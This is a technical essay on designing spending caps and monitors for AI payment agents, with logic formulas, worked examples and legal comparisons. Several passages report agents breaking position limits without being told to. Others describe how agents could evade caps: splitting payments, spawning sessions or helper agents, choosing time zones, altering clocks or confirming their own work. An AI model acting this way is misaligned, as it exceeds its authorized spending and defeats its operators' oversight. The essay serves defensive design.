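Wu and colleagues instructed agents to get round the limit of 500 units, either by splitting transfers or by changing the limit itself, and tested how well three kinds of check stopped them. The results therefore describe the checks, not the agents' own inclinations. A check on single calls had an accuracy of 50.0% for four of the five models that produced usable runs, and 98.3% for the fifth. Because the test mixed the two kinds of attack, the 50.0% is not a success rate for splitting alone. A language model acting as judge had an accuracy of 43.3% to 100%, and a check on the running total had 100% for all five models. Wu and colleagues describe their experiments as illustrations of a mechanism, and their proof predicts the perfect score of the running-total check.

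There is little direct evidence on whether agents split payments without being told to. The closest comes from *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026), which tested eight models on economic decisions with legal or institutional limits. In one set of cases, an agent managed a portfolio and had to keep its holding of a risky asset under a position limit. When the agents had only a target for returns, two models broke the limit in 92% and 94% of the decisions they carried out, and two more did so in over 30%. None of the eight complied when a user explicitly asked them to break the limit.

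These agents exceeded a limit rather than splitting an amount to stay under one, and splitting may be more or less common. The result suggests that an operator cannot infer much from an agent's refusal of an explicit request to break a rule. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are several releases old, and newer ones may behave differently.

Large tests of payment agents have mostly not measured splitting. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) replayed 4,371 attacks, written by participants in a public contest, against 14 models. Some levels had per-transaction and daily caps, but the benchmark counted payments to forbidden recipients, not splits. At the levels that restricted recipients, the authorization check refused 187 of 25,640 transfer calls, only 13 of them for exceeding a limit. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check.

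Some operators may prefer to detect splitting from its pattern instead of setting a cap. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested statistical detectors on synthetic payment traffic. Their detectors flagged 53% of the 30 sessions that contained structuring, the legal term for splitting transactions to stay under a threshold. With so few sessions, the margin of error is about 19 percentage points either way. The detectors flagged none of the 27 sessions in which payments rotated among payees, and 6.5% of legitimate sessions. Srivastava and Paul work for Gordon AI, a company in this field, so they had little reason to publish weak results for their own detectors.

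Checking an agent's stated reasoning for plans to split a payment works only partly. A widely used scanner for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) gave a score of 0 to a sentence in which an agent announced such a plan. A language model used as a judge gave the same sentence 0.95, but it also wrongly flagged 13.3% of harmless reasoning. A cap on total spending avoids this trade-off because it doesn't require judging whether three payments are one purchase. It therefore also blocks three unrelated purchases if their sum exceeds the cap.

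### Splits that survive a cap

Because each group has its own total, k groups with a cap of C each allow k·C altogether. With a cap of $250 per payee, an agent can spend $1,000 by paying four payees $250 each, in three or more calls per payee. The same is true of other grouping variables.

| The cap is for each | Payments that escape it | Grouping that adds them up |
|---|---|---|
| agent and payee | one agent's payments to several payees | agent |
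| agent and account | one agent's payments from several accounts | agent |
| session | one agent's payments in several sessions | agent |
| agent | payments by several cooperating agents | owner of the agents |

The number of groups matters most when the agent can increase it. An agent that can start a new session or create a helper agent can give itself a new cap each time, so k·C has no upper limit. If a rule must use such a variable, a second rule can limit k. For payees, the second rule could be the formula from the previous section that counts different payees, or a fixed list of permitted payees. A cap per session would also have missed almost all of the settled payments in the production data that Srivastava and Paul used, because only 0.47% of them had a session identifier, though all had an agent identifier.

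To cap all the agents of one person or company, the log has to record who owns each agent. If an event owns(p,u) marks the registration of agent u by owner p, this formula computes one total per owner:

`(s <- SUM a; p ONCE[0,1440) (pay(i,u,v,a) AND (ONCE owns(p,u)))) AND s > 250`

The sum now runs over agents as well as payees and calls. An agent without a registered owner matches no p, so its payments are missing from every total, and a second rule has to report them:

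`pay(i,u,v,a) AND NOT (EXISTS p. ONCE owns(p,u))`

*Concordat* uses another method to prevent cooperating agents from multiplying a budget. When an agent hands work to a child, *Concordat* subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. If a parent with $250 gives a child $100, the parent keeps $150, and the two of them and any further children they create can never spend more than $250 in total. A child also can't have an unlimited budget for something that is limited for its parent. This method needs no shared total that every payment must update, but other agents can't use a child's unspent money unless the child returns it.

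All of these groupings depend on knowing which names refer to the same person or company. If a supplier appears in the log as V1 and V2, a cap per payee lets the agent pay it twice the intended amount. Kurady and colleagues list this as a limit of their own design, because aliases or several accounts make the program add up the wrong set of payments, and a more complete log does not correct that. A coarser total can avoid the problem. For example, aliases among payees do not affect a cap on everything that leaves one bank account, because that cap does not group payments by payee.

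Time also divides payments into groups. A cap of $250 a day permits $7,500 in 30 days and $91,250 in a year, and a $1,000 invoice passes in four daily parts. This is separate from the bursts that can occur at the boundary between two calendar windows. The usual remedy is to add caps over longer periods. Here are a 30-day cap (43,200 minutes) of $2,000 and a lifetime cap of $10,000:

`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,43200) pay(i,u,v,a)) AND s > 2000`

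`(s <- SUM a; u ONCE pay(i,u,v,a)) AND s > 10000`

A cap over a longer period has an effect only if it is lower than the total that the shorter-period cap already allows. For example, a 30-day cap of $7,500 would add nothing to a daily cap of $250. Only the lifetime cap limits the total of a slow series of payments that continues indefinitely. It will also eventually stop any agent that keeps spending, so in practice the operator has to review the agent periodically and renew its budget.

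All of these caps also need call numbers, because the equal parts of a split payment would otherwise merge.

### The cost to ordinary purchases

Coarser groups and longer windows put more unrelated purchases into the same total. An agent that spends $100 on each of 22 working days stays under a daily cap of $250 but reaches a 30-day cap of $2,000 on the 20th working day. An agent that buys for three departments might exceed a cap on its total spending even if no department has bought anything unusual.

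The purchases in Colombia show how hard it is to tell splitting from repeat business. *Discretion at the Margin* looked for siblings of each small purchase, meaning other purchases by the same public body, in the same product family, published within 45 days. Purchases just below the cutoff were no more likely to have a sibling than those far below it. They were slightly more likely to have one from the same supplier, by 0.6 percentage points on a base of 2.0%. On those figures, most such pairs are ordinary repeat purchases even close to the cutoff, and a rule that treated every pair as a split would usually be wrong. The study concludes that splitting occurs but explains little of the clustering below the cutoff.

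For a fleet of agents, a joint cap can be much lower than the sum of the individual caps without blocking many more payments. Suppose each of 16 agents legitimately spends $100 a day on average, with a standard deviation of $50. A cap of $250 per agent is three standard deviations above the average and rarely blocks a legitimate payment, but together the 16 caps allow $4,000 a day. The agents' total spending averages $1,600 a day and, if their spending varies independently, has a standard deviation of 50·√16 = $200. A joint cap of $2,200 is then also three standard deviations above the average. Adding this joint cap to the individual caps reduces the most the fleet can spend in a day by almost half. If the agents are busy on the same days, for example before a holiday, the joint cap has to be higher.

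### The US rules on structuring

US law on cash transactions uses both a rule about totals and a rule about intent. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. *Aggregation*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or on behalf of the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank totals cash in and cash out separately, combining transactions from all its US branches. Deposits made at night, over a weekend or on a holiday count toward the next business day's total. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reported in September that the Treasury was considering higher reporting thresholds.

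This regulation works like a cap grouped by person, except that exceeding the total triggers a report instead of blocking the transaction. It applies whatever the customer's reasons are, but only if the bank knows whose transactions they are. That condition is the legal counterpart of the problem with aliases.

A customer can still stay under the daily total by using several days or several banks. *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, a separate 1986 statute in the U.S. Code, makes it a crime to structure a transaction with one or more financial institutions in order to evade the reports. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

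According to FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, structured transactions can be of any size, on one or more days and at one or more banks, and need not exceed $10,000 at any one bank on any day. Their purpose makes them structuring. The manual warns examiners not to assume structuring if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should first look into the customer's history and the nature of the deposits.

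A cap gives a definite answer in the same case. A program with a limit of $10,000 over seven days would refuse the second deposit, whether the customer was hiding money or running a busy shop, while a limit of $10,000 a day would allow both deposits. The ban on structuring can reach splits across any number of days and banks because investigators can ask about purpose. A trace of tool calls doesn't record purpose, and in the cases that Kurady and colleagues describe, there is no purpose to find. The rule about totals is therefore the better model for a decision made at the moment of payment.

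An operator can still follow the examiners' advice by sending payments over the cap to a person instead of refusing them outright. This is expensive for agents that make very small payments. Srivastava and Paul found a median payment of $0.007 in their production data and assumed that one human review costs $1, or 143 times as much. They conclude that a person can review such an agent only as a whole, once enough evidence has accumulated. Above a median payment of about $0.50, review is no longer the main expense, and a person can examine individual payments.

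## Choosing the window and the clock

A total also depends on the period it covers. Agent A paid $300 between Monday 10:00 and Tuesday 00:15, New York time, which breaks a cap of $250 a day only if all four payments fall within the same day. A day can be a sliding window, which covers the last 24 hours, or a calendar window, which runs from midnight to midnight in a stated time zone.

| Meaning of "a day" | A's totals | Over $250? |
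|---|---|---|
| the last 24 hours | $300 at Tuesday 00:15 | yes |
| a date in New York | $240 on Monday, $60 on Tuesday | no |
| a date in UTC | $180 on Monday, $120 on Tuesday | no |
| a date in Tokyo | $300 on Tuesday | yes |

UTC, the world's reference time, is five hours ahead of New York in January, so A's third payment, at 23:30 on Monday in New York, falls on Tuesday in UTC. Tokyo is 14 hours ahead of New York, so it is already Tuesday there when A makes its first payment.

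### How much each window allows

Under a calendar cap, an agent can spend up to twice the cap within a period no longer than the calendar window. Let C be the cap and T the length of every calendar window. The boundaries between windows are T apart, so any stretch of length T that includes only one of its endpoints contains exactly one boundary. Payments before the boundary fall in one calendar window, and payments from the boundary onwards fall in the next. Each group totals at most C, so the whole stretch totals at most 2C.

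A can reach this maximum in two minutes, even with its per-call limit of $100. It pays $100, $100 and $50 at 23:59 and the same amounts again at 00:01. Each date's total is exactly $250, but A has spent $500. An agent can do this without intending to evade the cap. If it keeps retrying a refused payment late in the evening, the payment will succeed at midnight and draw on the new day's budget. Similarly, a limit of 20 calls per clock hour allows 40 calls in the two minutes around the hour.

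A sliding cap has no such gap. It also implies the calendar cap, as long as the calendar window is no longer than the sliding one. At the last payment on any date, the sliding total includes all of that date's earlier payments, because they were made less than 24 hours before.

Calendar windows are easier to explain, and they match bank statements and monthly budgets. Under a daily calendar cap, the agent can pay again at midnight. Under a sliding cap, the time depends on the agent's earlier payments. A's fourth payment would have to wait until 10:00 on Tuesday, when the first $90 leaves the window. The sliding window is better for limiting the damage from a faulty agent. If a product offers only calendar windows, a daily cap of $125 keeps the total for any 24 hours within $250, but A could no longer pay two $90 bills on the same date.

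### Token buckets

Many rate limiters use a token bucket, which has no window. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on computer networks, describes a notional bucket that gains tokens at a steady rate r and holds at most B tokens. Sending a packet uses tokens, and if the bucket holds too few, the network can delay, drop or mark the packet. For a spending limit, one token can represent one cent.

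An agent can spend at most B + rt in any stretch of length t, because the bucket holds at most B at the start and at most rt flows in during the stretch. To keep the total for any 24 hours within a cap C, the operator therefore has to choose B and r so that B plus 24 hours' refill is at most C. A bucket of $250 that refills at $250 a day allows up to $500 in 24 hours, although it looks like a cap of $250 a day.

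| Limit | Most in two minutes | Most in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| sliding cap of $250 | $250 | $250 |
| calendar cap of $250 | $500 | $500 |
| bucket of $250, refilled at $250 a day | $250.35 | $500 |
| bucket of $100, refilled at $6 an hour | $100.20 | $244 |

The last bucket would delay agent A's second $90 payment until 23:20. The first payment leaves $10 in the bucket, and by 14:00 it holds $34, too little for the second. A bucket suits many small payments at a fairly even rate better than a few large ones.

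The bound also shows how to write the rule in MFOTL. An agent breaks it if, counting from some earlier payment, it has spent more than B + rt. It is enough to start the count at a payment, because moving the start of a stretch forward to its first payment lowers the allowance without changing the sum. With $100 and 10 cents a minute, the formula is

`(s <- SUM a; u, x ((ONCE (EXISTS j, w, b. (pay(j,u,w,b) AND ts(x)))) AND (ONCE (pay(i,u,v,a) AND ts(y))) AND x <= y)) AND ts(t) AND 10 * s > 1000 + (t - x)`

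The variable x is the time of an earlier payment, t is the present time, and s is everything the agent has paid from x onwards. The last comparison is s > 100 + 0.1·(t − x), with both sides multiplied by ten to avoid fractions. At A's second payment, with x = 600, s is 180 and the allowance is 100 + 24 = 124, so the formula is true.

A limiter can store the bucket's level and the time of the last change instead of evaluating anything so long. If all calls count the same, it only needs to store one time. The Generic Cell Rate Algorithm, which the chapter also covers, stores the time when the next call is due and accepts calls up to a fixed amount of time early. After each accepted call, it sets the due time to one interval after the old due time or the current time, whichever is later. With an interval of three minutes and an allowance of 57 minutes, an idle agent can make 20 calls at once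 and then one every three minutes, for a total of 39 in the first hour.

### Writing sliding and calendar windows

A sliding window is the time bound on ONCE, as in the cap formula with ONCE[0,1440). The choice between a round and a square bracket after 1440 matters for agents that run on a schedule. If an agent spends $200 at exactly 10:00 every day, its total at 10:00 is $200 with the round bracket and $400 with a square one.

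However, if the logger rounds timestamps down to whole minutes, the square bracket is safer. Payments at 10:00:50 on Monday and 10:00:10 on Tuesday are less than 24 hours apart, but their timestamps differ by exactly 1,440 minutes, so the round bracket would leave out Monday's payment. Timestamps in seconds reduce this error to under a second.

MFOTL has no built-in dates, so a calendar window needs some marker for the boundary. One option is an event, midnight(), that a scheduler writes to the log at the start of each date:

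`(s <- SUM a; u ((NOT midnight()) SINCE pay(i,u,v,a))) AND s > 250`

The inner formula matches every payment not yet followed by a midnight event. With a midnight event at timestamp 1440 in A's trace, the totals are 90, 180 and 240 before it and 60 after it.

The order of the entries determines which date a payment at exactly 00:00 counts towards. SINCE requires `NOT midnight()` only at time points after the payment, so a payment in the same entry as the midnight event or a later one counts towards the new date. A payment in an earlier entry counts towards the old date, even if its timestamp is also 1440. The scheduler should therefore write the midnight event before anything else with that timestamp.

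If the midnight event is missing, two dates merge, and MonPoly would report A for a total of $300. An extra midnight event is worse because it resets the budget, so the agent must not be able to write one. The event must also appear on nights when no agent is active. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, presents EnfGuard, an enforcer that evaluates its rules at every clock tick and every event and can add events of its own. Such an enforcer could supply the midnight event itself.

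The other option is to compute a label for the date and group by it. A's timestamps count minutes from midnight on Monday in New York, so dividing by 1,440 and rounding down gives 0 for Monday and 1 for Tuesday:

`(s <- SUM a; u, d ONCE[0,1500) (pay(i,u,v,a) AND ts(t) AND d = t / 1440)) AND ts(n) AND d = n / 1440 AND s > 250`

The formula computes one total per agent and date. The condition on n, the present time, keeps only today's total. Without it, MonPoly would keep reporting yesterday's breach. The window of 1,500 minutes is long enough for a 25-hour day, and the date label separates today's payments from any made the day before.

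The date label is `(t + 300) / 1440` for UTC and `(t + 840) / 1440` for Tokyo. A's first payment has timestamp 600, and 600 + 840 is exactly 1,440, so the payment falls at midnight in Tokyo. Rounding down assigns it to Tuesday. If the rule assigned midnight to the date that is ending, Tokyo's totals would be $90 on Monday and $210 on Tuesday, and A would be under the cap.

A fixed offset works only in places that never change their clocks. Elsewhere, the formula needs a function that computes the date from the timestamp and a named time zone. Basin and colleagues' logic allows functions in formulas, but if a tool lacks this one, the logger can add the date to each payment as another argument. Labels like this also work for weeks and months, and they let one log cover agents in different time zones. They are usually the better option because a label can't go missing while its payment stays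 in the log.

### Clock changes, months and time zones

On 2 November 2025, clocks in New York went back an hour, so the day lasted 25 hours and a 24-hour sliding cap did not imply the daily cap. An agent could have spent $250 at 00:10 and another $250 at 23:50, 24 hours and 40 minutes later. No 24-hour total would have exceeded $250, but the day's total would have been $500. A 25-hour sliding window avoids this, though it is stricter than necessary on ordinary days, since an agent that uses its full budget at 10:00 has to wait until 11:00 the next day.

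The bound of 2C also requires every calendar window to be at least as long as the sliding one. New York's clocks went forward on 9 March 2025, so that Sunday lasted only 23 hours. An agent could have spent $250 on Saturday at 23:45, $250 on Sunday and $250 on Monday at 00:15, all within 23 and a half hours, so the maximum in a sliding window that weekend was 3C.

Clock changes are also the reason to record timestamps in UTC. When clocks go back, local time repeats an hour, and a payment at 01:50 can precede one at 01:10. MFOTL requires timestamps that never decrease, so local time can't serve as the timestamp. The local date can be computed from the UTC timestamp.

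Months vary in length more than days do. A 30-day sliding cap does not imply a monthly cap in a month of 31 days, and even a 31-day window is an hour too short for October in the European Union, where clocks go back that month. Conversely, a monthly cap of $2,000 allows $6,000 within 30 days, because a 30-day window can contain the evening of 31 January, all of February and the morning of 1 March.

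A budget that renews on a chosen day of the month needs a rule for months without that day. The Android Open Source Project's *Usage cycle reset dates* gives one for limits on mobile data. Under this rule, a cycle set for the 30th renews on 30 January and then on 1 March. In a year that isn't a leap year, the cycle starting on 30 January has 30 days and the next has 29. Renewing on the last day of February would be just as reasonable, so the rule has to specify which day to use.

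A change of time zone can give an agent extra budget. If the operator switches A's cap from New York to Tokyo time at 14:30 on Monday, the date becomes Tuesday, and A may get a new $250 after spending $180. To prevent this, the operator can include payments made before the switch in the Tokyo totals and keep enforcing the New York cap until Monday ends there.

An agent that could choose the time zone for each payment could spend even more. Time zones run from 12 hours behind UTC to 14 hours ahead. At 11:30 UTC on a Wednesday it is still Tuesday in the westernmost zone, and at 11:00 UTC on Thursday it is already Friday in the easternmost. The agent could therefore use the budgets of four dates, $1,000 in all, within 24 hours. The rule should fix the time zone so that the agent can't set it in its calls.

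### Reset rules in existing products

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* covers limits on payment cards that businesses issue. All its date-based intervals start at midnight UTC, so a daily limit of $250 would allow A's four payments. In San Francisco, midnight UTC is 16:00 in winter and 17:00 in summer, so an agent there could spend two days' budget in one afternoon.

Cloudflare's *Spend limits* describes budgets for AI Gateway, a service that passes requests on to language models. Each rule has a rolling (sliding) or fixed window, and the gateway blocks requests over the budget until the window resets. The gateway records a request's cost only after the request finishes, so a request that starts just before a reset may count towards the new window.

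Product settings don't always mean what their names suggest. In LiteLLM's *Budget Reset Times and Timezones*, the documentation of another gateway for language models, a budget with the duration "30d" resets on the first of each month, so it covers a calendar month rather than a sliding window or fixed period of 30 days. Weekly budgets start on Monday, and the operator can set the time zone. In Emburse's *Spending Restrictions*, weekly card budgets start on Sunday, at midnight Pacific Standard Time for US accounts. Taken literally, that is 01:00 on Californian clocks in summer.

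### Which clock stamps the event

Several clocks could supply the timestamps, including those of the agent's own computer, the gateway that its calls pass through and the payment provider. The agent's computer is the worst choice because an agent that can change that computer's clock or write its own timestamps can make a recent payment look more than 24 hours old.

If a single clock stamps everything, a constant error doesn't affect a sliding window, because only the differences between timestamps matter. It does affect a calendar window. If the clock is 20 minutes slow, A's payment at 00:15 on Tuesday would be stamped 23:55 on Monday, and Monday's total in New York would be $300 instead of $240.

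With several clocks, the differences between timestamps are no longer exact. If any two clocks disagree by at most e, two payments less than 24 hours apart have timestamps less than 24 hours plus e apart, so the operator can widen the window by e, for example to ONCE[0,1442) for clocks that agree to within two minutes. A computer's clock may also step backwards when it synchronizes with a more accurate one. The logger should then repeat the last timestamp until the clock has caught up.

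Late entries are a bigger problem. Suppose A makes its second payment at 14:00 on Monday, but the record reaches the log at 16:00 on Tuesday. If the logger stamps the record on arrival, the timestamps stay in order, but the payment's timestamp is 26 hours late. At 00:15 on Tuesday, the sliding total is 90 + 60 + 60 = 210. When the late record arrives, the first payment has left the window, so the total is again 210. MonPoly would never report A, although A spent $300 in less than 15 hours.

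The logger can't stamp the record with 840 either, because the timestamps would then decrease. It could hold all entries for a day and sort them, but this would delay every verdict by a day. Another way is to keep the arrival time as the timestamp and record the time of payment as an ordinary argument, t:

`(s <- SUM a; u, x ((ONCE (EXISTS j, w, b. pay(j,u,w,b,x))) AND (ONCE pay(i,u,v,a,t)) AND t <= x AND x - t < 1440)) AND s > 250`

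For each payment time x, the formula adds up the agent's payments in the 24 hours up to x. The total of $300 at x = 1455 shows up only when the late record arrives, which is soon enough for an audit but too late to stop the payment. To block payments, the gateway has to record each call before passing it on, so that no entry is late.

### Windows that start at an event

A window can also start at an event, such as a person's approval. EU payment law has an example. Payers must normally confirm electronic payments by strong customer authentication, which combines at least two kinds of proof: something they know, something they possess or a physical characteristic. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets payment providers skip this step for small payments, within limits that run from the last strong authentication. These are the limits in the current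 consolidated text, dated 12 September 2023:

| Limit | Remote payments | Contactless payments in shops |
|---|---|---|
| amount of the payment | €30 | €50 |
| total of previous payments since the last authentication | €100 | €150 |
| number of payments since the last authentication | five previous ones | five |

The limit on the single payment always applies. The regulation joins the other two limits with "or", and the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in *Contactless payments at point of sale* that a provider applies only one of them.

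The limit applies only to the total of previous payments, so a new payment can take the total above it. A payer who has spent exactly €100 since the last authentication can make one more exempt remote payment of €30, for a total of €130. For contactless payments, the total can reach €200. If the provider counts payments instead, a sixth remote payment is still exempt because only five came before it, and the total can reach €180. The counting rule for contactless payments omits the word "previous", which suggests a maximum of five payments.

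To write the remote limit as a formula, let rpay(i,c,a) record a remote payment of a euros with card c, and let auth(c) appear in the same entry if the payer authenticated that payment. The following formula finds payments that exceed the limit on the running total:

`rpay(i,c,a) AND NOT auth(c) AND (s <- SUM b; c ((NOT auth(c)) SINCE (rpay(j,c,b) AND NOT auth(c)))) AND s - a > 100`

This formula has the same structure as the one with the midnight event, except that each card has its own reset. The second `NOT auth(c)` inside the sum excludes the authenticated payment itself. Since `s` includes the current payment, the formula subtracts `a` before comparing the total with 100.

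The rule must also specify which events restart the window. According to the EBA, the contactless limits reset when the payer next authenticates a transaction in a shop or at a cash machine, but not a remote payment. The log must therefore distinguish these two kinds of authentication. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, the EBA adds that the remote limits apply to the account holder, with a separate total for each payment instrument but not for each person authorized to use the account. An agent that pays with its owner's card would therefore share a total with the owner.

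These limits may change. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council of the EU adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026, but that the European Parliament still had to vote. According to Zammit and Savona, of the law firm WH Partners, the agreed text clarifies the exemption for small payments and instructs the EBA to update the technical standards on authentication.

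An operator can use the same design for an agent, with a budget of $250 that renews whenever a person confirms the agent's work. Such a window depends only on the order of events, not on clocks or time zones. But it doesn't limit spending over time, because an owner who confirms ten times in a day grants ten budgets. An agent that can reach its owner's password and phone might even confirm its own work. Adding a sliding cap limits the total in both cases.

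## Deciding what counts as spent

Even with the window and the clock fixed, a total depends on which payments it includes. The formulas so far use a single event, pay(i,u,v,a), as if a payment happened all at once. In practice, a payment can take days to settle after approval, it can fail, and the payee can refund it. A cap has to specify what it counts at each of these stages.

### The life of a payment

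When an agent proposes a payment, the gateway that its calls pass through allows or refuses it. An allowed payment is pending until the payment provider reports an outcome. It then settles, meaning the money moves, or fails. The payee can also reverse a pending payment, cancelling it before any money moves, or refund a settled one.

Card payments go through the same stages under different names. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations* describes how an approved purchase creates an authorization. Stripe holds the amount in reserve until the merchant captures (collects) it, the merchant voids the authorization, or the authorization expires.

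To tell the stages apart, the log needs several events in place of pay(i,u,v,a):

| Stage | Event | When the gateway writes it |
|---|---|---|
| proposed | ask(k,i,u,v,a) | agent u makes attempt k at payment i, of amount a to payee v |
| allowed, then pending | allow(i,u,v,a) | the gateway approves the payment and reserves the amount |
| settled | settle(i,u,v,a) and end(i) | the provider confirms that the money has moved |
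| failed, reversed or expired | end(i) | the provider confirms that the payment is off |
| refunded | refund(i,j,u,v,c) | refund i brings back the amount c from payment j |

The event end(i) closes the reservation for payment i, whatever the reason. Attempts and payments have separate numbers because an agent may need several attempts to make one payment.

### Four ways to count

Suppose that agent A's two days went as follows. On Monday at 13:55, A tried to make its second $90 payment to V1. The call failed, and A repeated it at 14:00. Both payments to V1 settled at 18:00, and at 20:00 V1 refunded the second one. The two $60 payments to V2 are still pending at 00:15 on Tuesday. Four conventions for counting give four different totals for the last 24 hours:

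| Convention | What goes into the total | A's total |
|---|---|---|
| attempts | every call A proposed: three of $90 and two of $60 | $390 |
| reservations | pending and settled payments | $300 |
| settled payments | the two payments to V1 | $180 |
| net of refunds | pending and settled payments, minus the refund | $210 |

These are the formulas for the first three, in the same order:

`s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) ask(k,i,u,v,a)`

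`s <- SUM a; u (((NOT end(i)) SINCE allow(i,u,v,a)) OR (ONCE[0,1440) settle(i,u,v,a)))`

`s <- SUM a; u ONCE[0,1440) settle(i,u,v,a)`

In the second formula, the SINCE part matches payments that the gateway has allowed and that have not yet ended, and the ONCE part matches payments that settled in the last 24 hours. A payment moves from the first part to the second when it settles, so the formula never counts it twice. The formula for net totals needs more care and is discussed with refunds below.

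Counting attempts works for a rate limit, because a call puts load on a service whether or not it succeeds. Under a spending cap, though, counting attempts would let a refused request block later payments. If A asked to pay $300 and the gateway refused, that request alone would put the total above the $250 cap, and A could pay nothing for the next 24 hours.

A cap that has to stop a payment in advance should count reservations, since they include money that A has committed but not yet paid. A total of settled payments is useful for accounting afterwards. A net total fits a budget in which refunded money should become available again, but it has weaknesses as a safety limit.

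### Why pending payments have to count

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) presents a research system that counts only completed payments as spent. Agents use it to pay for data, one request at a time, through a simulation of UPI, India's instant payment network. An unpaid request creates a record in the state CHALLENGED and returns a price. When the agent pays, the record changes to INITIATED and then SETTLED, and the agent receives a token. The record becomes CONSUMED when the agent exchanges the token for the data.

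The system has a limit of $10 per request and a daily budget of $100. Before each settlement, it adds the new amount to the day's total and refuses the payment if the result exceeds the budget. The total includes SETTLED and CONSUMED records. In a test with 20 requests of $10 each, the system allowed ten with the budget check and all 20 without it.

Leaving out CHALLENGED records makes sense, because an agent that has only seen a price has not agreed to pay it. Leaving out INITIATED records is harmless in the simulation, where settlement follows at once. But Uddin and colleagues state their guarantee for all accepted requests, while the check adds up only settled ones. The two totals match only if every accepted request settles before the next check. Uddin and colleagues list connecting the system to real payment providers, which may confirm a settlement much later, as future work.

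With such a provider, the check would fail to limit spending. If settlement took two days, the total would stay at zero until then, and every $10 request would pass because 0 + 10 is less than 100. Under agent A's limits, only the per-call limit of $100 and the rate limit of 20 calls an hour would restrict spending, and they allow 960 payments, or $96,000, before the first one settles. To fix this, the total only needs to include INITIATED records as well, which are the system's equivalent of reservations.

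A two-day delay is realistic, since a purchase usually settles one or two days after its authorization, according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*, a guide to payment cards for AI agents. The guide advises operators to add up authorizations as they come in. Stripe's spending limits include both authorizations and captures. Lithic, which runs card programs for other businesses, also counts both authorized and settled amounts, according to its *Velocity Limit Rules*. Software for metered services can work the same way. For example, Khan's budget library reserves an estimated amount before each call to a language model and returns the unused part afterwards.

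The reservation formula counts a payment while it is pending and for another 24 hours after it settles. If A spends $250 on Monday at 10:00 and the payments settle on Wednesday at 10:00, A cannot pay anyone until Thursday at 10:00. In return, the formula limits both what A commits and what leaves the account in any 24 hours, as long as payments settle for the amounts reserved.

An operator can instead count each payment for 24 hours from its approval. To do this, the operator removes the time bound from `settle` in the formula and adds the condition `EXISTS b. ONCE[0,1440) allow(i,u,v,b)`. A could then spend $250 on Monday and $250 on Tuesday, and if both amounts settled on Wednesday, $500 would leave the account that day. This is usually acceptable for card payments, because the cap is meant to limit the agent's decisions, and the agent doesn't control when a merchant collects the money.

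### When a reservation ends

A reservation should last until the provider can no longer take the money, which can be long after the agent stops waiting for a reply. Until May 2024, Lithic counted unsettled authorizations toward spend limits for a fixed period. In *Spend Limit Improvements*, Zhang (2024) announced that each authorization would instead count until its own validity window ended, which can take up to 30 days.

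Stripe lists cases in which a merchant captures an authorization after it has expired. Suppose a $100 reservation for A expires, A spends its full $250, and the merchant collects the $100 on the same day. A has then spent $350. The reservation formula includes the late capture because its second part counts settlements whether or not a reservation is still open. This blocks further payments by A until the total falls, but it does not prevent the $100 overspend.

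If A's call at 14:00 times out, the provider may have received it and paid V1, or may never have received it. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026), a system for running long-lived agents, treats the outcome of such an operation as unknown. The system may ask for a receipt if the provider supports receipts, but it must not conclude from a missing reply that nothing happened, or simply send the call again. If it has confirmation that the operation never started, it releases the reservation. Otherwise, it charges the full reserved amount unless it has a better measurement.

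If the gateway releases the $90 but the payment went through, A can exceed its cap by $90. If the gateway keeps the reservation but the payment failed, A has $90 less to spend until someone discovers the failure. The second mistake is safer, and it is the default under the reservation formula because a payment without an end(i) event stays in the total.

This also means that a lost end(i) event can block part of a budget forever. A second formula can report reservations that have been open for at least seven days (10,080 minutes), so that someone can look them up with the provider:

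`(NOT end(i)) SINCE[10080,*) allow(i,u,v,a)`

The star means that the interval has no upper bound.

### Failed calls and retries

Suppose A's attempt at 13:55 had timed out instead of failing, and its reservation had stayed open. If the retry at 14:00 had its own payment number, the log would contain three reservations of $90, and A would be over its cap at $270 when it had meant to spend $180. With a shared payment number, both attempts produce the same match, (2, A, V1, 90), which the sum counts once. The merging that drops equal payments from a carelessly written total prevents double counting here.

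The rate limit should still count both attempts, so it uses k instead of i:

`(c <- CNT k; u ONCE[0,60) ask(k,i,u,v,a)) AND c > 20`

If the log kept only one entry per payment, an agent could call a failing service hundreds of times without reaching its limit.

Merging two attempts in the log is safe only if the provider merges them too. Payment providers do this with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to a payment and repeats with every retry. In tests by Uddin and colleagues, ten repeated requests with the same key returned the original token instead of paying again. The system they tested rejects a retry with a different key if the payment has already settled.

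If A chose a new key for each retry, a provider that relied on keys alone could pay V1 twice while the log showed one payment. The gateway should therefore send the key itself, using the payment number. It should also refuse a retry with a different amount, because a retry of $95 after an attempt of $90 would produce two different matches and add $185 to the total for one payment.

Many metered services charge for every attempt, including ones that produce nothing useful. Each attempt is then a separate payment and needs its own payment number. Khan describes retry loops that cost a few cents per attempt and can add up to thousands of dollars before anyone notices. At five cents an attempt, a cap of $250 stops such a loop after 5,000 attempts, while a limit of 20 calls an hour keeps its cost to $1 an hour.

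If a rate limit counts every attempt, an agent that keeps asking can lock itself out. With a limit of 20 requests an hour, an agent that asks every two minutes makes 30. Once it passes the limit, its refused requests keep the count above 20, so the gateway refuses every later request too. To avoid this, the gateway can write `refuse(k)` in the same entry as a request it refuses, and the formula can count `ask(k,i,u,v,a) AND NOT refuse(k)`. The agent can then make up to 20 calls an hour, however often it asks.

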